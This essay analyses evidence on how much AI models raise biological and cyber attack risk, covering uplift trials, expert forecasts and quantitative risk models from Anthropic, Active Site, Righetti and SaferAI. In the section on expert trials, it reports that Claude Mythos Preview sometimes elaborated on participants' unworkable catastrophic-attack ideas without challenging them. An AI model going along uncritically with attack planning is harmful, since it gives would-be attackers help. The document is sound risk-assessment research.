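No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper line of 5 in this trial. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have given a ratio of only 4.

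### Where the 2.8 came from

Anthropic attributes both thresholds to a "threat analysis" that it hasn't published. But it says it estimates how often attackers would complete a whole weapons project with and without an AI model, and uses a probabilistic model to translate trial results into real-world uplift. The thresholds seem to come from that work on real attacks. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" and says it applied a similar threshold to them to be conservative.

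If a model really did multiply attackers' chance of success by 2.8, the yearly risk of a catastrophe in the first section's invented example would rise from one in 20,000 to about one in 7,100, and the model would account for 64% of the new total. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the baseline risk, so Anthropic must have assumed something about that baseline to call 2.8 acceptable, and outsiders can't check what it assumed.

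A ratio of scores also isn't the same as k. Suppose the score is the chance of getting each step of an attack right, and the attack needs five independent steps. The control group's chance of getting all five right would be 0.25⁵, or 0.1%, and the Opus 4 group's would be 0.63⁵, or 9.9%, so k would be about 100. But the trial's scores are also compatible with a k of about 1, if attackers mostly fail because of poor laboratory skills and the model doesn't help with those.

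In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the results more modestly, writing that they demonstrate the "underlying plausibility" of a model helping a malicious non-expert more than the internet would.

### From paper to the laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers, mostly from Active Site, gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. All participants had internet access, and the researchers randomly chose 77 of them to also have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked on five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was how many completed a core sequence of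 three of these tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

People with models got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the core task that novices found easiest, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit, but a large benefit looks unlikely for these novices and models.

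Models helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a written answer only describes. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed on the task the researchers checked.

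Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. The novices at Active Site also did better than experts expected on the easiest core task, which was supposed to depend on hands-on skill. They struggled more with another core task that required data analysis, because the models often gave them wrong answers. Better models could fix that without improving anyone's hands-on skill, so the disappointing result from 2025 may not hold for newer models.

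### Trials with trained biologists

The CB-2 threshold is mainly about teams backed by experts, so novices are the wrong group to study for it. Anthropic ran two trials with PhD-level biologists for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. None of the participants had a background in weapons or biodefense.

In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

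| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Its average was still well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

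Small differences between the models probably mean little. People using Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people using the older Opus 4.5, a difference nearly as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Conditions also differed, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the other groups had three days.

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Five attempts aren't many, but if more attempts give the same result, the trial mostly measured the model's own ability, and developers could learn much of what it showed without recruiting anyone.

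The other trial tested something closer to the danger that CB-2 describes. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, again with up to 16 hours each. The expert graders found no plan that was both credible and substantially better because of the model. Even one such plan would have concerned Anthropic. The graders also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

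Looking for a single dangerous plan makes more sense than looking at the average, because one successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. But ten people is a small sample in which to find one. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 later urged Anthropic to expand its trials with human participants and to develop new tests with third parties.

### Larger trials and smaller ones

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran one of the largest planning trials so far, with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with a search engine and another with an unreleased frontier model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second.

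They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard, and the developers then added safeguards and retested the model. The biological scenario showed the least uplift. Neither this result nor Anthropic's figure of 2.53 refutes the other, despite the apparent conflict, because the models, tasks and scoring were all different.

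Having so many participants reduces the effect of chance, but not how much the results depend on the graders' judgment. Experts estimated how likely each plan was to cause at least 100 casualties. Technical experts gave the biological plans that people wrote with the model's help an average of 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations gave the same plans about 20%.

Past attacks give some reason to doubt such estimates. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 387 chemical plots, of which 214 led to a release and 11 caused 100 or more casualties, so only about 5% of releases were that severe. Yet the technical experts gave the model-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of a release and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would cause them. Real attackers may often have aimed for less harm than the participants did, but that probably doesn't explain the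 whole difference.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, which is also one of the smallest. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus, with help from either Beam, the company's first downloadable model, or Kimi K3, a rival downloadable model. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's 56 points made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

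Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial showed that most novices made almost no progress in five hours, but it couldn't measure what either model adds to internet access, because every participant had a model. Reflection AI used a rival's current model as its baseline, which can hide a risk that the two models create together. It also treated the person who scored 56 as an outlier, but if one novice in ten can get that far, that score is arguably the trial's most important finding.

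### Which links in the chain a trial measures

The table lists the steps of an attack, from the first decision to the final death toll, and matches each to λ (attempts), p (success) or q(s) (growth past the threshold).

| What has to happen | Term | What the trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody decides to attempt an attack | λ | Nothing, because researchers recruited the participants |
| The model helps despite its safeguards | p | Very little, because researchers usually removed the safeguards |
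| The attacker makes a workable plan | p | Plan scores and critical failures |
| The attacker obtains materials and a laboratory | p | Plans on paper only |
| The laboratory work succeeds | p | Success on separate, harmless tasks |
| Nobody discovers the project | p | Experts' guesses |
| The damage passes the threshold | q(s) | Experts' guesses about 100 casualties, far below COVID-19 |

Only the planning and laboratory rows contain direct measurements, and those come from different people doing different tasks. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and never required participants to combine their tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also cautions that better information may not be enough to overcome practical barriers such as getting access to a laboratory or dangerous materials.

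A trial can therefore show that a model changes people's performance on a proxy task, but not how many people will attempt harm, whether a real attempt would succeed, or how many would die. A longer or more realistic trial would improve the estimate of p but not of λ, because paid participants aren't a sample of people who want to start a pandemic.

### Why a small trial can't detect a rise from 1% to 2%

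The size of these trials is a serious limitation, even for p. Suppose 1% of attackers would succeed without a model and 2% with one, so the model doubles the risk and k is 2. Now suppose researchers test 40 people on a perfectly realistic task, 20 in each group.

If a trial has 20 people in each group, and each person's chance of success is 1% without the model and 2% with it, the chance that nobody in the control group succeeds is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For the assisted group it is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The chance that nobody in either group succeeds is therefore 55%. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least five of the 20 assisted people would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the chance of five or more succeeding is less than one in 25,000.

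The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300, so the trial needs about 4,600 people. If each of them spent as long in the laboratory as Active Site's novices could, the trial would take about 720,000 hours, or roughly 360 years of full-time work. If the success rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about ten times as many people.

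Active Site's trial, with 153 participants, had this problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculated afterward that this left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their result is weak evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a moderate one.

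Planning trials avoid the problem by grading the quality of everyone's work instead of counting successes. Ten people in each group are enough to detect a difference between scores of 25% and 63%. But the researchers then have to convert a score into a chance of success, and the trial provides no method for doing this.

### What universal failure can rule out

Defenders of these trials can reply that a trial doesn't need to measure a small difference if everybody fails. The 3/n rule, applied earlier to years without a catastrophe, also gives an upper bound on the success rate when all n people fail. None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, and the exact version of this rule puts the success rate for similar people below 22%, with 95% confidence. With 100 people and no successes, the limit would be about 3%. Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it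 out, so the success rate for the whole project should be lower.

This is a good argument and probably the best use of a small trial. It lets a developer reject the worst possibilities without knowing anything about λ or q(s). But the limit applies only to people working under similar conditions. Participants had hours or days, whereas a real attacker might have months to find mistakes and try again. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to allow for this when judging how complete a plan was.

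A low upper bound on the success rate doesn't bound k either. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the 18 critical failures in Anthropic's virology trial are independent and equally likely. An average of 5.6 failures, as with Opus 4.5, would then mean that 0.12% of protocols had none, and an average of 4.3, as with Mythos Preview, would mean that 0.73% had none. That is a sixfold increase, yet a trial of a dozen people would almost certainly record no successes with either model. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the true figures will differ, but a trial can easily miss a large relative increase when every participant fails.

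*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it takes much more evidence to show that a model crosses a threshold such as CB-2 than to conclude that it falls short. To show a crossing, a developer needs evidence that comes close to complete weapons development, which no one can ethically collect. Developers who rely on failed plans for reassurance should also decide in advance what level of partial success would worry them.

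Any such limit becomes outdated as models improve. In Anthropic's planning trial, the ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 for Opus 4, released about three months later. In the virology trial, if the average kept falling at the rate it did from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it would reach Anthropic's mark of 1.8 about two months after Mythos Preview. At the slower rate from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it would take about nine months. These are crude extrapolations from a few participants, but they suggest a limit lasts for months rather than years. Better software built around the same model could shorten that further.

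Careful trials can take so long to run and publish that stronger models come out first. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. They warned that their results might not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Anthropic no longer repeats its original planning trial for each leading model. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the company used the Opus 4 result as evidence about Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier that might need only weaker safeguards, because the strongest models get the stricter safeguards whatever the result. The figure of 2.53 therefore describes a model from May 2025 and doesn't show how much later models would help the same kind of novice.

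## Forecasts and risk models: attempts to put a number on it

Turning the result of an uplift trial into a yearly chance of catastrophe requires numbers that no trial provides, such as how many people would try to cause one and how many others would die. Three projects did this in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the final probability, Luca Righetti of GovAI multiplied six factors together, and SaferAI modeled cyberattacks step by step.

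### Asking experts for the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

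Respondents then considered thirteen hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. At a severity threshold of 100,000 deaths, Δ(s) would be 1.2 percentage points a year, and the fraction of attributable risk would be 80%.

Neither number exactly measures how much risk AI adds. The 0.3% already accounts for whatever AI the respondents expected by 2028, so it isn't a forecast for a world without AI. A conditional forecast also reflects what else people would infer if the condition were met. Someone who learned that AI had matched top virologists by early 2026 might conclude that AI was improving quickly at everything else too, and some of the extra 1.2 points may reflect that.

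Safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI, according to the experts' median forecasts. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept leading models proprietary and made them resist attempts to bypass their safety training, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

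Most respondents expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

Taken literally, the survey therefore implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. But when the institute asked a similar question later, the median forecast was still 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It began after the nonprofit Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. The 77 respondents (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

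The groups were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Still, if experts had believed that such a score meant a fivefold increase in risk, the second median should have been much higher. Once a model passed the test, they may have decided it mattered less than they had thought. That could be a sensible correction or a habit of explaining away warnings, and the forecasts alone don't show which.

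Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the second group put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. The first sample may not have been typical of the field. The institute invited about 1,500 experts to a survey that it said could take 5 to 15 hours, and only about 3% completed it.

We can't tell from the historical record which respondents are right. At 0.3% a year, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in 80 years would be 79%. But if people caused the 1977 influenza, the rate since 1946 has been about four times the median forecast.

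### When forecasters could check their answers

Respondents to the second survey also predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, so some of their forecasts can be checked. The median forecast was that 12% of people with only the internet and 27% of people with AI models would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%.

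Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so scaling all their forecasts up or down would not correct them.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial result. Their median forecast for a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Opinions also converged. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial result and the chance to see one another's forecasts, but seeing other people's forecasts can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

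The most useful questions were about larger effects, such as a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold difference raised the median outbreak forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A 50% success rate raised it to 1.3%.

Both answers are consistent with about a third of the existing risk growing in proportion to novices' success and the rest staying the same. For example, if novices succeed five times as often, 0.1% grows to 0.5%, and adding the unchanged 0.2% gives 0.7%. The other two-thirds or so might not grow because it comes from accidents, states and trained biologists, or because laboratory skill doesn't remove every obstacle. A developer who multiplied the whole baseline by the ratio from a novice trial would get a much higher estimate than these forecasters did.

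### Righetti's chain

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made each of these steps explicit. He considered attacks by one to five people acting without a terrorist organization or a state, which leaves out groups like Aum Shinrikyo and the expert-backed teams that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold mainly covers. The attackers use a virus that spreads between people, and an attack counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

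The model divides potential attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money. The table gives Righetti's central estimates for the world without the new AI help.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Degree and wealth statistics |
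| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Expert surveys and interviews |
| Share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Past plots, other crimes and experts |
| Number who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Reference classes, adjusted by judgment |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Experts' opinions |
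| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the number of capable attacks per year. For biology PhDs, that is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.3/1,000,000, or about 0.006. The three groups sum to 0.0077, or one attack every 130 years. Multiplying by 20% gives a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, the same as Righetti's published estimate.

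He then supposed that a randomized trial found AI raised the share of STEM graduates who could make influenza virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%. He also assumed that AI could help them write plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. In this scenario, the yearly number of attacks changes as follows.

| Group | Attacks per year before | Attacks per year with AI |
|---|---|---|
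| Biology PhDs | 0.0059 | 0.0117 |
| STEM graduates | 0.0016 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 0.0003 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 0.0077 | 0.0564 |

An attack would occur every 18 years, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 1.1% (Righetti's own figure is 1.05%). The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about tenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

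Righetti reports an increase from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year. He values each life at about $8.75 million, so the additional 12,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of roughly $100 billion. The annual figures are averages, because in most years nobody would die and very occasionally millions would.

Multiplying the central estimates in the table gives about twice as many deaths as Righetti reports, 3,800 before and 28,000 with AI. The results differ because he reported the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain factor many thousands of times. His 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. If the results are roughly log-normal, the mean is about four times the median. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the mean, so $100 billion is probably too low even if every input is right.

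### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported factor because governments collect data on degrees and wealth, but Righetti still had to extrapolate from American data to the rest of the world.

Estimates of laboratory success are based mostly on opinion. In an earlier study, a panel of 12 experts put the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. The institute's survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Righetti also used surgical error rates as a rough check. He chose 20% for the PhDs, well below the panel's range for highly skilled people.

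For practical obstacles such as avoiding the police, Righetti compared several reference classes. Individuals obtained a biological agent in 10 of 48 recorded attempts. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, while 2 of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target. Many rates, including 26%, are reasonable given that spread. His text gives 50% for novices, but his tables give 26% or 33%. Using 50% would raise the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic with AI from 1.1% to 2.0%.

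The hardest factor to estimate is how many people would try. Righetti judged that over 30 years, about two people with STEM degrees had pursued biological weapons and might have chosen an epidemic if they could, which gives 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Known plots against American presidents give a rate of about 0.08. Some of the institute's respondents gave answers as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspected they had misread the question. He settled on 0.3 for PhDs, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 3.

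Righetti based his estimate of the chance that a release grows into an epidemic largely on private conversations with experts. He multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which gives 16%, and rounded the result to 20%.

### Changing one guess at a time

The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions and leaves everything else at its central value.

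| Assumption | Epidemic risk per year before | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.15% | 1.1% | 1.0 point |
| PhDs ten times less likely to try | 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.9 points |
| PhDs ten times more likely to try | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.0 points |
| Everyone ten times less likely to try | 0.015% | 0.11% | 0.1 points |
| Everyone ten times more likely to try | 1.5% | 11% | 9.7 points |
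| AI changes only STEM graduates' laboratory success | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |

If PhDs are ten times more likely to try, the risk without AI is already higher than Righetti's central estimate of the risk with AI. If everyone's willingness to try changes by the same factor, AI still makes an epidemic about seven times as likely, but the risk it adds, Δ(s), varies by a factor of 100. The ratio is therefore much easier to estimate than Δ(s).

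In the last row, the trial result that defines the scenario, 10% more STEM graduates succeeding, accounts for only about a third of the added risk. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that such a model would also double the PhDs' success rate, make STEM graduates and others twice as willing to try, and help people without STEM degrees. These are plausible guesses, but the trial wouldn't test any of them. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advised researchers to report uplift separately for each kind of user and not to extrapolate from one group to another.

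No trial has yet found the effect that the scenario starts from, though Active Site tested models from mid-2025 on somewhat different tasks.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to his, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had read his reasoning before they answered. He had also used the institute's survey for several inputs, so the survey, the model and the review aren't independent of one another.

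### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a better subject for this kind of risk model because they happen all the time. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from December 2025, SaferAI's researchers multiply the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. They use AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, instead of one hypothetical trial. Once experts have estimated the risk at several scores, a developer could test a new AI model and estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

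SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For each, the researchers began with attackers who used little or no AI. They used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. They then asked how these numbers would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

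Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They used a form of the Delphi method, discussing their disagreements and then estimating again. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

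For seven of the nine scenarios, the total estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. It rose significantly further if AI could reliably complete every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, and AI didn't consistently help either amateurs or skilled attackers more. The researchers recommended against using the exact numbers for decisions and presented them mainly to show where people disagree.

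Because experts' time is scarce, SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts. Their estimates of increases in quantities were often much smaller and had less uncertainty, especially for highly capable AI. Their estimates of total risk were also lower. If the same pattern holds in scenarios that no human panel assessed, the estimates for those scenarios are probably too low and their ranges too narrow.

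Later evidence supports that worry. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared models' answers to a question about AI risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, five times that of the models' answers, and newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. Asking ten language models may therefore provide much less independent information than asking ten people.

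A human expert checked all the values that the simulated experts produced for implausible ones. Such a check is good at catching extreme values but much less likely to catch a set of plausible values that are all somewhat too low, which is the error the comparison with human experts suggests.

### A successor in 2026

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) used SaferAI's method to look for thresholds that could apply to every company. It started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

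They chose the model's parameters themselves and described them as illustrations. The result also scales with the baseline, so it runs from about $14 billion to $136 billion across that range. About 73% of the result comes from commodity crime such as phishing, where defenders already use AI heavily. Even if better defenses cancelled all of that, $18 billion would remain.

SaferAI argues that numbers make a model easier to test, since people would notice if a predicted tenfold rise in damage never happened. That's true of a tenfold rise, but an increase of $67.9 billion is only 14% of the $500 billion baseline, which is itself uncertain by a factor of ten. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed.

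Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time. No model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts that April, and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The researchers didn't base the threshold on the dollar estimate, and they say it would stand even if their harm figures changed. This approach is sensible, but it means the risk model mainly explains why the capability matters and doesn't determine the threshold.

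For biological weapons, they followed the same steps but did not estimate the number of attacks or the harm from each one, because they concluded that the evidence was too thin for a defensible number. Righetti had estimated both a year earlier, mostly from survey answers and analogies. They disagree with Righetti about whether a rough estimate is better than none.

They also pointed out that a simple chain can underestimate risk. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps assumes that there is only one way through each. If an attacker has two independent routes through a step, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting through is 19%, but a model that includes only one route would put it at 10%.

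### Different baselines and different harms

| Study | World before the AI change | Harm measured | How it treats the largest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2028 as respondents expected it, including some AI | Chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Counts everything above the line equally |
| Righetti | Attackers without the new AI help | Chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and expected deaths | Uses a range of 0.1 to 10 million deaths |
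| SaferAI | Attackers with little or no AI | Expected dollars per year | Uses estimated damage per attack |
| Anterola and colleagues, on cyberattacks | Cybercrime without AI | Expected dollars per year | Keeps damage per attack fixed |

Because of these differences, nobody can add the results or rank them. The institute's 0.3% is higher than Righetti's 0.15%, even though it is for a death toll ten times larger. But the institute's question covers anyone who might cause an epidemic, including states and organized groups, while Righetti's covers only very small groups. The institute's second survey also explicitly included accidents.

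Expected harm per year also differs from the chance of passing a severity threshold. Anterola and colleagues use California's $1 billion as a reference point, but warn that it applies to a single incident, while their own figure is a yearly total made up largely of small crimes. A model could add $67.9 billion of cybercrime a year without causing one billion-dollar attack. Righetti's claim that his AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" has a similar problem. His $100 billion is an average over many years, while OpenAI seems to describe the size of a harm if it happens. By that measure, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be far above OpenAI's threshold, and the question would be how likely it was.

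### Events beyond the record

None of these studies directly estimates the chance that AI causes a disaster on COVID-19's scale or larger. The institute came closest, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, and one can extend its estimate to higher death tolls with the tail indices (α) from past epidemics. If α is 0.62, about 6% of epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people kill more than 10 million. If α is 1.05, under 1% do. The 1.2 percentage points that AI added to the yearly risk at 100,000 deaths then become 0.07 or 0.01 points at 10 million, depending on which past outbreaks one uses to estimate α.

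Righetti's main scenario includes few epidemics that large. He based his range on natural epidemics, from roughly the size of an Ebola outbreak to "slightly smaller than COVID". If the range describes individual epidemics and follows a log-normal curve, one epidemic in 20 would kill more than 10 million people and about one in 2,000 would kill more than 100 million. Among natural epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, about one in 25 has killed more than 100 million. Epidemics of that size would therefore be much rarer in his scenario, even allowing for the different minimum size.

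Most of the estimates he compared put the average epidemic at 1 to 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore came from disasters that have happened once or never.

In a second scenario, Righetti supposed that AI could also help design a virus that judges considered comparable to COVID-19, which is close to what the CB-2 threshold covers. He raised the range of deaths to between 0.1 million and 100 million, with a central value of 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000. Nearly all of the increase came from severity. Righetti chose the new severity range by judgment, so the scenario includes epidemics deadlier than COVID-19 but adds no new evidence about them.

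Forecasters have also directly estimated the chances of larger disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports superforecasters' estimates of the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people: 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. These work out to about 0.05% a year. The questions weren't about AI, and their threshold is well above COVID-19's death toll.

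That compares with a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The larger disaster is 800 times the size of the smaller one but only six times less likely, which implies a tail index (α) of about 0.27, far lower than the estimates for natural epidemics. At α = 0.62, an epidemic 800 times larger would be about 60 times less likely. The comparison is crude because different people answered the two questions in different years.

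The forecasters might reasonably believe that engineered pathogens would be far deadlier than natural ones. Or they might have trouble telling very small probabilities apart, so that one in 300 and one in 2,000 both just mean "unlikely". Their forecasts for natural pandemics look more consistent. They gave a 3.62% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of a natural catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Those two answers imply α = 0.56, close to what Cirillo and Taleb found. People may be able to extrapolate sensibly when they have some history to work from.

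Newer technical work doesn't solve the problem either. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would continuously update its estimates of an AI system's risk while people use the AI. They define risk as expected harm and assume that this average is finite, which holds for everyday failures but not for catastrophes with a tail index below 1. They leave the measure of harm to whoever applies their method, and they don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

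### Is a bad number better than none?

Many researchers object that multiplying guesses gives false precision. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in method. The laboratory trial and the larger planning trials have since improved the evidence on what models can do, but there is still very little evidence on how many people would attempt an attack.

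The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a model multiplies six factors, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about 15. If they all push the result the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 729. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each factor separately assumes the errors are independent. But an expert who underestimates how hard laboratory work is may also underestimate the other obstacles, and researchers who consult the same small community will tend to share its mistakes. The published ranges may therefore be too narrow, even though they are already wide.

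Righetti raises some of these problems himself. People who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable than average, so he raised his estimate of their chance of overcoming the other obstacles, by judgment rather than a formula. He also notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

The usual reply, which is largely right, is that a company that avoids numbers still makes the same guesses. A company that releases a model has decided that the added risk is acceptable, which requires some belief about how many people would misuse the model and what they could do. Because the analysis behind Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it used better assumptions than Righetti's.

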